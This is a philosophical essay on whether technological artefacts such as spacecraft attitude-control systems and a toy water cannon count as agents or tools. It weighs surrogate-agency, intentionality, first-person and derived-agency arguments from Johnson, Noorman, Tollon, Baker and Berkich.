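# Are technological artefacts agents or tools? Spacecraft attitude control, water cannons and the criteria that separate them

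## The spacecraft, the water cannon and the question

Philosophers of technology disagree about whether anything that people make can act. Some hold that machines are always instruments, however elaborate, and that only the people who design and use them are agents. Others hold that certain machines are agents too, at least of a modest kind. Much recent writing on the question concerns artificial intelligence, but the question also arises for simpler devices, where the reasons for the disagreement are easier to see. Two such devices are the system that keeps a spacecraft facing the right way, which can work for years with nobody at the controls, and a toy water cannon, which does nothing until a person aims it and pumps it by hand.

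### How a spacecraft holds its attitude

A spacecraft's attitude is its orientation, the direction it faces rather than its position. Attitude matters because much of a spacecraft's equipment has to point at something. The dish antenna on an interplanetary craft, for example, must point to within a fraction of a degree of Earth or communication fails, according to NASA's *Chapter 11*, part of an introduction to spaceflight. Cameras also need aiming, and an engine fired in the wrong direction sends the craft the wrong way. NASA's *Space Vehicle Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, calculates that a satellite 500 kilometres up needs an accuracy of about 0.003 degrees to keep a laser range finder on a single house.

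A spacecraft left to itself slowly turns. Sunlight presses on it, gravity pulls slightly harder on its near end than on its far end, and in low orbit thin air drags on its solar panels. The attitude-control system corrects this with sensors, a computer and actuators, the devices that do the pushing.

The star tracker, a kind of camera, is the most precise of the common sensors. It picks out bright stars, and software matches them against a star map in the spacecraft's memory. The system needs more than one reference, because the craft could roll about the line to a single star without that star appearing to move. The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, use the Sun and the star Canopus. A gyroscope measures rotation directly, without a view of the sky, so it covers the periods when the star tracker has no stars in view. Its readings drift over time, so engineers measure the rate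 of drift and the computer corrects for it, though imperfectly.

The computer stores the desired attitude and compares it with the attitude the sensors report. It sends the actuators a command to reduce the difference, then repeats the process with a new reading. NASA likens this to a household thermostat, which switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. Engineers call this feedback control, or closed-loop control, because the sensors feed the result of each correction back to the computer. An open fire has no such loop. Somebody adds logs, and the fire heats the room without adjusting to its temperature.

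Spacecraft turn mainly by using thrusters and reaction wheels. Thrusters are small rockets mounted away from the craft's centre of mass, so that a short burst turns it. Reaction wheels are heavy wheels driven by electric motors. When a motor spins its wheel up in one direction, the craft turns in the other, and slowing the wheel has the opposite effect. Reaction wheels are easy to confuse with gyroscopes, which may also spin but supply information to the computer rather than carry out its commands. The steady push of sunlight gradually adds momentum to the wheels, which the system must periodically shed, usually by firing thrusters. The Hubble Space Telescope instead used magnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, because thruster exhaust could have dirtied its optics.

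An attitude control system can be small. NASA lists a complete unit for small satellites, with three reaction wheels and a star tracker, that weighs 0.47 kilograms. Attitude control systems often have other functions too. According to NASA (2021), they can steer the craft during an engine burn and end the burn once their accelerometers measure the desired change in speed.

The Voyagers show how far such a system can work from any human operator. Since 1977 their thrusters have nudged them back and forth within a narrow band of permitted error, which had used up about three quarters of the 100 kilograms of propellant aboard by December 2012. Both craft are more than 90 times as far away as the Sun is from the Earth. A radio signal takes over twelve hours to cover that distance, so nobody on Earth could make these corrections by remote control. But people wrote the software and chose the attitude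 it maintains, and they can send a different one.

Some spacecraft hold their orientation without using sensors or a computer. Gravity keeps a satellite with a small weight on the end of a long boom pointing nose-down towards the Earth, to within about ten degrees. Engineers count this as attitude control too, though nothing aboard measures or compares anything. The philosophical dispute is mostly of interest for active control, which uses sensors and a computer.

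### What the water cannon does

The water cannon is the Stream Machine DB-1500, a plastic toy for pools and boats, not the vehicle-mounted kind police use. According to KK's short product review, *Stream Machine* (2004), the only moving part in these toys is a fat piston with a handle. Pulling the handle sucks water into the tube in about two seconds, and pushing it shoots the water back out through the same opening for at least thirty feet (nine metres). The DB-1500 has two barrels and is about 24 inches long. The retailer Backyard City Pools lists its range as up to fifty feet on its product page, *Stream Machine Water Launcher (24 inch)*.

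The operator does everything else. She chooses a target, judges the distance, allows for the wind and watches where the water lands. If it falls short, she raises the muzzle and pumps again. This correcting loop resembles the spacecraft's, but the sensors are her eyes and she does the comparing in her head. The device supplies a tube that turns her push into a long jet, which she could not produce with her bare hands, and nothing further happens if she puts it down.

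### "Agents or tools"

The spacecraft and the water cannon are examples from Tollon's (2019) master's thesis at Stellenbosch University, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*. Tollon uses them to explain an account by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who write on the ethics of technology. On their account, artefacts can be agents in the limited sense that they contribute causally to what people bring about. Such artefacts may be far from any human being in space and time, like the attitude control in a spacecraft orbiting the Earth. Or a person may deploy them directly, as when someone fires the DB-1500, a water cannon with a range of twenty metres, according to a footnote. Tollon then raises what he calls a fair question, whether it makes sense to consider artefacts like these agents at all or whether it would be better to think of them as tools.

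Tollon therefore groups the water cannon with the spacecraft, and his example of a tool is a hammer. Following Johnson, he prefers the word "agent" for the first two because their makers have encoded human intentions in them, whereas he says a hammer cannot perform its task independently of human manipulation. That is true of the hammer, but it seems just as true of the water cannon, and it is not obvious why the cannon should be grouped with the spacecraft. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, a later paper by Tollon, covers the same ground in much the same words, but it keeps only the attitude control and hammer examples and omits the water cannon.

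The original pairing is still worth keeping because it puts into one class two devices that differ in almost every respect other philosophers have thought important. Whether a criterion separates them therefore tells us something about what it measures. Tollon has since called it misguided to ask whether artificial systems "really are agents", because, he argues, agency is something people ascribe. He says this in an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work.

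An artefact is a physical object or program that people made for a purpose. The definition includes purpose because people also make footprints, which nobody would count as artefacts. Tollon takes a shorter definition from Johnson and Noorman, an object made by a human being, which leaves purpose out. A tool is an artefact that someone uses as a means to their own end. An agent is something that can act, as opposed to something that things merely happen to or through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* likewise defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. It adds that in a very broad sense agency is virtually everywhere, since anything that causes a change in something else can be said to act on it, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, but they disagree about how much narrower.

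Under these definitions, one thing can be both a tool and an agent. A shepherd uses a sheepdog as a means to an end, and the dog clearly acts. A dog is not an artefact, but the example shows that being used does not rule out being able to act. Showing that an attitude-control system is a tool therefore does not show that it isn't an agent.

Agency is also distinct from moral agency. A moral agent, as Tollon uses the term, is capable of actions that it makes sense to judge by moral standards, and philosophers have traditionally taken this to mean that it can deserve praise or blame for them. On most views, a cat that takes a fish off the kitchen table has done something, but it would be silly to hold the cat morally responsible. The agency that Johnson and Noorman attribute to artefacts such as attitude control doesn't involve responsibility either. If a control system turned a satellite's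 antenna away from the Earth and the operators permanently lost contact, someone could call the system an agent and still look for the fault among the engineers. Some of the resistance to calling machines agents probably comes from taking the word to imply blame. Moral agency requires the ability to act, but an artefact may have that ability without being a moral agent.

### Two questions and two ways of answering them

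The question about the spacecraft is easily confused with a different one. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes the problem of action from the problem of agenthood. The problem of action is whether a given stretch of behaviour is something the system does or something that merely happens to it. A person who raises a hand in greeting is acting, but a person whose hand goes up because of a magnetic pulse to the brain is not, though the movement may look the same. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers of action have mostly studied healthy adult humans, whose ability to act nobody doubts, so they have gone straight to distinguishing actions from mere movements. With an artefact, the problem of agenthood has to be settled first, because if a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is action.

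Sunlight turns the spacecraft, and the wheels then turn it back. The engineering difference between the two is real, but describing the wheels' correction as the craft's own action assumes that the craft can act, which is the point at issue. Wong does allow that deciding whether a system is an agent also requires some idea of which parts of its behaviour would be its actions if it were one. For the spacecraft, the obvious candidates are its corrections. It is hard to name any for the water cannon, since it only passes on somebody's push.

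The way people ordinarily talk about machines doesn't settle whether they are agents. NASA's textbook chapter describes the thermostat's controller as deciding what to do and knowing when to turn on the furnace, and it calls a spacecraft's sensors the system's eyes and ears. Sceptics about machine agency, as Wong reports them, would treat this as just a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains or that scarecrows frighten birds. They may be right, but it takes an argument to show that a spacecraft is no more an agent than detergent is.

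Wong sorts the arguments by the kind of evidence they rest on. In an architectural approach, one starts from systems that everyone accepts as agents, identifies the internal organisation that gives them the capacity to act, and checks whether the doubtful case has it. Wong compares this to a physiologist's method. In a behavioural approach, one works more like a field biologist with an unfamiliar species, and asks whether what the system does makes better sense if one treats it as an agent. Architectural accounts tend towards chauvinism, because a requirement drawn from studying people or animals may rule out other designs for no good reason. Behavioural accounts attribute agency too widely, since people readily see it even in simple geometric shapes moving on a screen. Wong concludes that a verdict needs both kinds of evidence, and adds that people would withdraw an attribution of agency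 if they learned that nothing inside the system could support it.

An observer outside the spacecraft would see it swing back after every disturbance. An engineer who opened it up would find the sensors, computer and wheels that account for this, whereas in the water cannon the engineer would find a piston. A water cannon in use may also look purposeful, because it can hit a moving target time after time, until the observer notices the person holding it. Behaviour and internal mechanism both put the spacecraft nearer to being an agent than the water cannon, but deciding whether it is near enough requires a criterion.

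Philosophers have offered several criteria for agency. Johnson and Noorman's criterion is that an artefact carries out tasks on people's behalf, with its makers' intentions built into how it works. The standard conception of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, limits agency to beings that can act intentionally, usually from beliefs, desires or intentions. A criterion closer to engineering is feedback control, in which a system measures its distance from a wanted state and acts to reduce it. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues require that a system have its own goals, meaning goals that serve to keep it in existence. Daniel Dennett's test is whether one can successfully predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The most generous criterion requires only that the artefact make a substantial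 difference to what happens.

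## The case for calling artefacts agents that act for people

In law and business, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does when she sells a house for its owner. In a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman say they think artefacts can be agents in a similar way. The claim is modest, because an agent of this kind pursues someone else's ends rather than its own. The idea also seems to suit a spacecraft that keeps its antenna pointed at the Earth for people who are too far away to steer it.

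### Three meanings of "agent"

According to Johnson and Noorman, people who call an artefact an agent may mean that it has causal efficacy, that it acts for someone, or that it is autonomous.

An artefact has causal efficacy if it makes a difference to what people do and to what happens. The chapter's examples are a thermostat, which controls a refrigerator's temperature unattended, and a gun, which fires when someone presses the trigger. Tollon's spacecraft and water cannon closely resemble this pair, which probably explains why he put two such different devices together. Both are agents in this sense, as are bridges and playpens, so causal efficacy cannot separate the spacecraft from the water cannon.

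Johnson and Noorman add that artefacts have their effects only in combination with people. Even the refrigerator in Johnson's kitchen, which seems to look after itself, needs electricity, which depends on power company staff and on Johnson paying the bill. She also has to buy the food and put it in. Johnson and Noorman call this arrangement of people and equipment a sociotechnical system. They think it can be useful to single out one part of the system by calling the refrigerator an agent, because doing so draws attention to how much artefacts contribute and to the decisions of the people who design and install them.

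The spacecraft is also part of a larger system, since pointing an antenna at the Earth is of little use unless somebody there is listening. But this kind of dependence doesn't rule out agency. Johnson and Noorman observe that an aircraft's automatic pilot works only as part of a larger system, and that the same is true of the human pilot.

The autonomy conception, the most demanding of the three, requires an agent to think, decide and then act on its decision. Johnson and Noorman reserve this kind of autonomy for human beings, although engineers use "autonomy" for something much simpler. The conception of agency as acting for someone gives the strongest support for calling the spacecraft an agent.

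### Lawyers, stockbrokers and spacecraft

Johnson and the philosopher Thomas Powers had already worked out the comparison with human agents. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, they point out that debates about computers and moral agency usually assume an individual who pursues her own desires within moral limits. Lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers act for other people. A lawyer pursues her client's interests within the limits of her role, and her personal interest lies in fulfilling that role. Johnson and Powers call this surrogate agency. In the published chapter of the same title, Johnson and Powers (2009) offer it as an alternative to asking whether computers have anything like human intelligence or consciousness.

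They see several parallels between a lawyer acting for a client and a program acting for a user. The client authorises the lawyer to do a range of things to achieve a result the client wants, and the user starts the program to achieve a result the user wants. Both the lawyer and the program receive information from the person they serve and have to stay within certain limits. The attitude-control system fits this description well. Its operators want the antenna to face the Earth. They supply the desired attitude and a star map and decide how far the craft may drift before the thrusters fire, but nobody specifies the individual corrections.

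Tollon illustrates the same point with share trading. An investor once had to telephone a stockbroker, who found a buyer or seller and made the trade. Now the investor can use an online platform, or set a few parameters and leave the trading to a bot. The trade still serves the same purpose for the same person. Similarly, a spacecraft's attitude-control system does a job that somebody aboard could do by sighting the stars and firing the thrusters by hand.

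Johnson and Powers also note that a lawyer often has a duty to find out what she needs to know and keep it up to date, while the information a computer agent has depends on its program and its user. An attitude control system falls somewhere in between. It constantly takes new sensor readings, which keeps some of its information current, but it cannot find out whether the attitude in its memory is still the one its operators want, whereas a lawyer who was unsure what her client wanted would ask him.

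A person who fires a water cannon has not handed a task over to it, because she does the aiming, pumping and correcting herself. But an attitude-control system can carry on without the person it acts for. Acting for someone therefore separates the two devices, whereas causal efficacy does not. Tollon mentions attitude control under causal efficacy, but he treats acting for someone as a special case of causal efficacy. The special case covers machines that perform tasks on people's behalf and independently of them, which describes attitude control exactly.

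Johnson and Noorman themselves regard the comparison as a metaphor and warn against taking it too far. Tax software, for example, resembles an accountant in some ways but not in others. One difference, on their account, is that human agents have discretion and artefacts don't. As negotiations develop, a literary agent has to judge what her client would accept, and she couldn't work this out in advance from any set of rules. An artefact follows well-defined rules, and its behaviour may vary only in ways people don't care about, as when a clock runs a few milliseconds fast. The spacecraft's drift within its permitted error is harmless in the same way.

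This shows that the attitude-control system is a very limited surrogate, but it could still be an agent. A clerk who stamps forms according to a rigid rule has no discretion either, and he still acts. Anyone who says that the clerk acts but the spacecraft doesn't needs a different reason, such as that only the clerk has beliefs and intentions.

A more serious difficulty is that acting for someone is a way of acting. A lawyer can act for a client only because she can act at all. If we doubt that a spacecraft can act, saying that it acts for its operators does not remove the doubt. Johnson and Noorman could reply that they use "agent" in a weaker sense, for anything that performs a task somebody has delegated. The argument then depends on the difference between an artefact performing a task and a person using the artefact to perform it. Johnson's earlier work on how people's intentions get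 into the things they make offers a possible answer.

### Designer, artefact and user

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), starts from the fact that artefacts turn input into output in ways their designers arranged. A search engine, for instance, takes typed words and returns a list of results, although its programmers did not specify every result for every query. Johnson describes artefacts like this as "poised to behave in certain ways", and she calls this their intentionality. Philosophers normally use that word for the way a thought is about something or directed at it. Johnson uses it more loosely, to mean that a designed thing is directed at producing certain results because somebody made it that way. She does not suggest that it is conscious.

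Johnson argues that three sets of intentions or quasi-intentions are involved whenever a computer system does something: the designer's, the user's and the system's own. She uses a landmine to show how they combine. Soldiers bury the mine during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. The designer decided that the mine would explode under a certain pressure, and the soldiers decided where to put it. Their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off, even though none of them meant to kill this child. Johnson concludes that it is a mistake to treat the explosion as an autonomous act by the mine or as a natural event unrelated to human purposes.

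A correction by the spacecraft has the same structure. Engineers designed the system to reduce any gap between the actual and the desired attitude, operators chose the desired attitude, and the system then fired the thrusters. The water cannon also has a designer and a user, and the main difference is timing. The cannon's user acts at the moment the water comes out, while the spacecraft's operators may have chosen the attitude months before the thrusters fire.

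Johnson uses this account to reach a middle position on the moral status of computers. According to the traditional theory that she adopts, a moral action is an outward event with an internal cause and an effect on someone it can help or harm. She thinks computers can meet these conditions but not a further one, that the internal cause must include an intention to act, which she thinks arises from human freedom. So computers are not moral agents, but they are not morally neutral either, because people gave them the capacities through which they help and harm. Johnson calls them moral entities, meaning that people should include them in what they judge morally when they judge an action. A stone that rolls down a hill and injures someone is not a moral entity, because nobody designed it to do anything.

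### Does encoding an intention make something an agent?

Tollon's reason for preferring "agent" to "tool", that artefacts have intentions encoded in them, comes from this paper. But Johnson contrasts artefacts with natural objects, such as a stick. She attributes intentionality to "computer systems and other artifacts", which would include a hammer, since somebody shaped it for driving nails. She also says that the stick becomes a tool when a hunter throws it at an animal, because he is then using it as a means to his end. In her usage, then, a tool may or may not embody a designer's intentions.

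The water cannon certainly embodies its designer's intentions. Somebody designed it to turn an input, a push on the handle, into an output, a long jet of water, and it is ready to do this whenever someone picks it up. If encoded intentions were enough to make an artefact an agent, the water cannon would be one, and so would the hammer that Tollon offers as a plain case of a tool.

His other reason for excluding the hammer, that it cannot do its job without a person handling it, may be the only one that matters. We can test this by keeping the encoded intentions the same and changing whether anybody is at the controls. An aircraft's automatic pilot contains the same intentions whether it is on or off, but when it is off the human pilot flies the aircraft. It might still count as an agent then, as a sleeping person does, but only because it could take over, whereas the water cannon could never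 take over from the person holding it.

Two things can also run in the same way but differ in whether people intended them to. Gravity keeps nearly the same face of the Moon towards the Earth, and in much the same way it keeps one end of a satellite with a weighted boom pointing down. Engineers fitted the boom for this purpose, whereas nobody arranged the Moon's orientation. If either of them is doing something for someone, it is the satellite. So running without a user makes something a surrogate only if people also gave it a purpose.

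Johnson could best reply by requiring both an encoded intention and the ability to run unattended. She already says that computer systems, because of their built-in intentionality, can behave "independently and without human intervention" once someone has deployed them. The encoded intention makes the task somebody's, and running unattended shows that this person has handed it over. The spacecraft meets both conditions. The water cannon fails because it cannot carry out its purpose alone. The Moon also runs unattended, but it fails because it has no purpose.

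The two requirements are also connected, so the reply is less ad hoc than it may look. When nobody will be at the controls, designers and operators must decide in advance what a person would otherwise decide on the spot. The makers of the water cannon did not need to choose a target, because the buyer would do that. A spacecraft needs its target in its memory, where an engineer can look it up and change it by radio. Both devices are built for a general use, but only the spacecraft stores the particular job that someone wants done. Tollon makes the related point that artefacts which act for people have human intentions built into their possible actions to a greater degree than other artefacts do.

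If Johnson requires only a purpose and unattended running, however, she will have to count some unlikely things as agents. The landmine has a purpose and can wait for decades with no soldier near it, and Johnson and Noorman accept that it acts on behalf of the people who put it there. But a farmer's fence also meets both requirements, since she put it up to keep sheep in and it does so all night while she sleeps, and hardly anyone would say that a fence acts. Johnson could exclude it by requiring a stored target as well, though this would also exclude the landmine and the satellite with the boom. She would then be relying on how the artefact works inside, which the comparison with lawyers doesn't cover.

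### Two senses of "autonomy"

By autonomy, engineers usually mean running without a user. Johnson and Noorman warn that this differs from moral autonomy, the capacity to choose freely how to act, which philosophers have traditionally taken to be the basis of moral responsibility. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Noorman's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws the same distinction. In computer science, the word tends to describe a system that can perform complex tasks for long periods in unpredictable environments without a person in the loop. A water cannon has neither kind of autonomy. The Voyager probes have a good deal of engineering autonomy, since they have held their attitude for decades with nobody steering them, but they have no moral autonomy because they cannot freely choose where to point.

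Tollon accepts the first two conceptions of artefact agency, causal efficacy and acting for someone. His objections concern autonomy. He thinks the word causes confusion even when writers try to keep its two senses apart, because readers take the engineering sense to imply the moral one. He quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand", and tests it against the example of a military drone. A person programs a location into the drone, which then flies there and carries out the strike without further help. The people there turn out to be civilians. The drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, but the mistake was human, and nobody would hold the drone morally responsible for the deaths.

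The example shows that engineering autonomy can exist without responsibility. It is an easy case, though, because a human chose the target. It also supports Johnson and Noorman, who say that operating independently is not enough to give a machine moral status.

Tollon's objection to the moral sense is more specific. Johnson bases moral agency on a human freedom that she describes as non-deterministic and somewhat mysterious. Tollon points out that this commits her to the view that people act freely only if prior causes do not fully determine what they do. Many philosophers reject that view, and it would be unfortunate to have to settle the dispute before saying anything about machines. Tollon mentions less demanding accounts of autonomy, such as the ability to govern oneself or to act on one's aims. He seems right that Johnson's argument against moral agency in computers rests on an undefended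 assumption. The surrogate view doesn't depend on it, however, because an artefact can carry out a task for someone without having any free will.

He also objects to the engineering sense, but less persuasively. He draws on Richard Alterman, who divides the life of an AI system into a stage of getting ready and a stage of running. If the system hits an error when it starts to run, its developers fix the bug and start it again, perhaps many times. Any intelligence it ends up with is a product of both stages, and people were heavily involved in the first. Tollon concludes that AI systems are not autonomous at the level of design, although the word may still describe what they do.

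But in the engineering sense, a machine's autonomy concerns only how it operates while it is running. Engineers designed and tested Voyager, and its operators can still send it commands, but they are too far away to control the thrusters as they fire. A machine that people have debugged can still run on its own, just as a locksmith who learned the trade from someone else can work alone.

### Who is responsible for what a surrogate does

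The comparison with lawyers is weakest on responsibility. A client gives a lawyer a task and some responsibility for how she carries it out, and can sue her if she falls below a certain standard of diligence or exceeds her authority. Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents too, perhaps before putting them into operation. They ask whether the computer agent, its designers or both should be accountable for meeting those standards.

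Johnson and Noorman answer more firmly that people delegate tasks to artefacts but never responsibility. If the hands of a clock start to go backwards, its owner says it is malfunctioning, and if she blames anyone, she blames the manufacturer. A traffic light takes over a task from a police officer directing traffic, but the two are not morally the same. Johnson and Noorman do allow that an artefact can be a moral agent in the narrow sense that somebody has given it a task with moral consequences, though the artefact is still not to blame for anything. A hospital machine that keeps a patient breathing is an example, and they say one might think of a landmine as an immoral agent.

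Their reason is that a human agent can explain her decisions and discuss the client's goals with him. Suppose a spacecraft's operators mistakenly command an attitude that would turn its antenna away from the Earth. A competent crew member would query the order, and one who noticed the mistake and said nothing would share the blame. Unless engineers had built in a check, the attitude-control system would hold the wrong attitude as accurately as the right one, and calling the system negligent would make no sense.

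Machines that learn make it harder to trace responsibility back to people. Johnson imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm, improving its methods as it goes. Eventually neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it works. She argues that this changes nothing important, because the program learns the way somebody programmed it to. The designer and the user have taken a risk by releasing something they do not fully understand, and should be careful about doing so.

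Other philosophers think machines could bear responsibility themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Sullins argues that a robot could be a full moral agent if it did a nurse's job without direct control and understood the duties that came with it. Sullins takes the idea of a role further than Johnson and Powers do, since the robot would have the role's responsibilities as well as its tasks. The encyclopedia also reports Hakli and Makela's objection that a robot's abilities come from engineering and programming, which undermines the autonomy it would need to be a moral agent. If they are right, the encoded intentions that help make a machine someone's surrogate also prevent it from being responsible for what it does.

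Tollon disagrees with Johnson on this point in his thesis, though not in the later paper. He thinks a machine may one day be morally responsible for a situation for which no human is, whether or not anyone could punish the machine. On Johnson's account, people always have some part in what an artefact does, because somebody designed it and somebody put it to use, but that does not mean any of them was at fault. If a spacecraft lost its orientation through a failure that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen, its designers and operators would have helped to cause the loss, but nobody might be to blame.

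## The case for calling artefacts tools

Philosophers who regard artefacts as tools deny that a spacecraft can act, whoever it serves. They usually start from an account of human action and argue that machines lack something the account requires.

### Acting for a reason

The standard conception of action, which goes back to Anscombe and Davidson, defines action in terms of doing something intentionally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar, which she did not mean to do. Alerting the burglar is still an action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". If she had alerted him by sneezing, the event would not have been intentional under any description, and so would not have been an action.

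Anscombe and Davidson also held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which typically combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. The woman wants to see where she is going and believes that the switch works the light. Davidson at first thought that having an intention was just having such a desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now treat intentions as separate states that help people plan ahead, but they still think people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally.

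Davidson's work also led to a causal theory, in which a movement is an action only if the person's desires and beliefs cause it in the right way. He imagined a climber who intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his grip on the rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His state of mind causes the movement he intended, but he does not let go on purpose, and his slip is not an action.

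The water cannon has no desires or beliefs, so on this view it never acts. When a woman soaks her friend with it, only she acts. The spacecraft's operators intentionally command it to face the Earth, and its later corrections carry out that command. So the operators keep the antenna pointed at the Earth, even if they are asleep when the thrusters fire.

It is less obvious that the spacecraft has no reasons of its own. Its memory stores the attitude its operators want, and its sensors measure its actual attitude. These states look a little like a desire and a belief, and together they cause the thrusters to fire. Most supporters of the causal theory require internal states that represent the world, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. Anscombe and Davidson also emphasised the ability to use such states as premises in reasoning. Someone who believes that a switch works the light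 can use that belief to read, to signal to a neighbour or to give a guest directions. A basic attitude-control computer only subtracts one figure from the other, which seems too little to count as believing something. Davidson went further and held that only creatures with a language have beliefs and desires.

### Baker's argument from the first person

Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, tried to show that machines are not agents without settling whether they can think. She allowed, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in a weak sense, meaning internal states with a content such as "2 + 2 = 4". Her argument has three premises:

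1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Anything that forms intentions must have a first-person perspective, which nobody can reduce to a third-person one.
3. Machines have no such perspective.

Baker treats the premise about intentions as a matter of definition. She takes her model of intending from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to be disposed to think and endorse a thought like "I shall do A". A person can intend to get to a lecture on time without ever putting that thought into words.

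That thought requires a first-person perspective because no name or description can replace the "I" in it. Baker imagines J. Johnson, a New York millionaire whom kidnappers hit on the head and leave by a road in Vermont. He loses his memory and finds work on a sheep farm, where he reads in the newspaper about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Intentions work the same way. If he thought only "J. Johnson shall go home", he would stay on the farm and expect somebody else to go.

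Baker argues that machines lack this perspective by looking at how they use the word "I". A computer can display first-person sentences, but so can a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". She describes a computer that answers questions about itself and a second machine. It answers correctly when the question calls for a name, but whenever the answer requires "I", it gives the facts about the second machine. A person could not make this mistake. Someone who says "I have heartburn" may be wrong that it is heartburn, but not about who has it.

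Baker also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective into a machine. Programs follow rules, and she thinks no rule leads from facts about a person to the realisation that one is that person. Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer.

Her comparison with a self-defrosting refrigerator suits the spacecraft well. The refrigerator defrosts itself only in the sense that it defrosts a refrigerator that happens to be itself. If engineers crossed the radio links of two identical satellites, so that each computer received sensor readings from the other satellite and controlled its thrusters, both computers would carry on as before. Nothing in either would register the change, whereas a person would be astonished if their decisions started moving somebody else's arms.

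### Berkich's reply

Don Berkich, whom Baker once mentored, thinks her requirements for having intentions are too strict and that she underestimates programs. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) first points out that Baker's title claims more than her premises support. To show that computers *can't* act, she has to show that machines must lack a first-person perspective, not just that they lack one now.

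Berkich then replaces Castañeda's account of intention with Davidson's. On that account, someone flips a switch with the intention of lighting the room if she is in favour of lighting the room, believes that flipping the switch will do it, and flips it because of these attitudes. This account doesn't use the word "I". Baker could object that the belief is still about oneself, since the woman believes that *she* will light the room. Berkich answers that to have a belief about itself, an individual must represent itself, but it doesn't need to be self-conscious or think of itself as "I". A spacecraft's computer arguably represents the craft, since it stores figures for the craft's own attitude.

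Berkich also says that Baker's requirement is too demanding for people. In Berkich's example, Thog the caveman sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree", he would lose seconds and perhaps his life. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Baker requires only that an agent be capable of such thoughts. Thog could have the intention while already climbing.

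Berkich is more convincing about programs. He compares Baker's idea of a program to a wind-up toy car with notched plastic disks. Each disk set the car's route, so whoever cut the notches determined everything the car did. But many machines get information that no programmer gave them. They have sensors, they learn by trial and error, and some programs write other programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers worked out their own routes by mapping the ground and comparing obstacles and slopes. Berkich thinks this comes closer to what Davidson described, though he calls it intention-formation of the crudest sort. Somebody would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. Davidson would have objected, since he denied that even animals have them.

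Attitude control falls somewhere between the toy car and the rovers. Its star tracker supplies facts that no programmer knew, such as how far the craft has drifted in the last minute. But the system does not compare alternatives as the rovers did, and a fixed rule links each reading to a correction. Berkich's reply therefore applies less well to the spacecraft than to the rovers.

It also does not refute Baker altogether. In *Baker's Argument*, a set of notes on the website of his university, Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, Berkich says that she asked whether a programmer could write a first-person perspective, when she should have asked whether any series of small, precise steps could produce one. He admits that nobody knows, and thinks the presumption is on her side for now.

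### The operated android and the programmed android

Even if a machine could form intentions of some kind, a sceptic might say that they really belonged to the people who made it. Berkich explores this objection in further notes from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*. The notes begin with an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who imagines an android that seems just like a human, although a programmer decides everything it does, if necessary from moment to moment. Wolf thinks it would be irrational to resent the android or feel grateful to it, just as it is irrational to resent a car.

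Berkich replies that someone who controls a machine from moment to moment is operating it rather than programming it. The android is like the remotely operated vehicles that people use on the ocean floor, whose operators see through onboard cameras, and all its agency belongs to its operator. If it plays a prank on you, you have every reason to be angry, because the operator played the prank and yelling at the android is a way of yelling at the operator.

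The same is true of the water cannon. A man who is sprayed in the face may shout at the person holding the cannon, and he won't wonder whether the cannon had a part in the decision. It would also be true of a satellite if its operators switched off the computer and fired each thruster by remote control.

Now suppose the programmer writes and loads the android's instructions, then has nothing more to do with it. Berkich says that if it then behaved exactly like a person, we would have as much reason to hold it responsible as we have to hold one another responsible. For less impressive machines, he gives the example of Ted, a paranoid survivalist who wants to kill anyone who enters his shack and uses strings and pulleys to make a gun fire when the door opens. If the gun killed the postman, a court should send Ted to a secure psychiatric hospital, and it would be absurd to hold the strings responsible.

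Ted then builds an armed robot, R2D3, which patrols the house and yard and compares the faces it detects with a database of friends. It adds anyone Ted talks to normally at the door, so the postman is safe. One day the postman is ill and R2D3, working exactly as Ted designed it, kills the substitute. We would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, but Ted would still be the one who belonged in hospital.

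The sceptic concludes that the robot, like the strings, has only agency derived from Ted, whereas an agent needs original agency. On this argument, no machine can be an agent, because someone designs and programs every machine, which gives it only derived agency. Learning makes no difference, because a machine that learns from rewards gets its agency from whoever gives the rewards. If it does something surprisingly sensible, the credit goes to its designer.

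Attitude control would then differ from the water cannon only in when people contribute. Programming does let people choose the attitude and work out beforehand how to correct a drift. But nobody noticed this morning's drift in advance or decided on this morning's correction. The engineers only settled what should happen after any drift. The spacecraft's sensors and computer do some of the work of someone steering by hand, whereas the water cannon leaves all the noticing and deciding to its user.

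A sceptic could answer that the correction merely happens, like the gun going off when the door opens. That may be true, but it would have to be because the spacecraft lacks something that action requires, such as beliefs or intentions. Having a designer would not settle the matter, and Berkich reports that Baker herself later denied that coming from a designer makes an object deficient.

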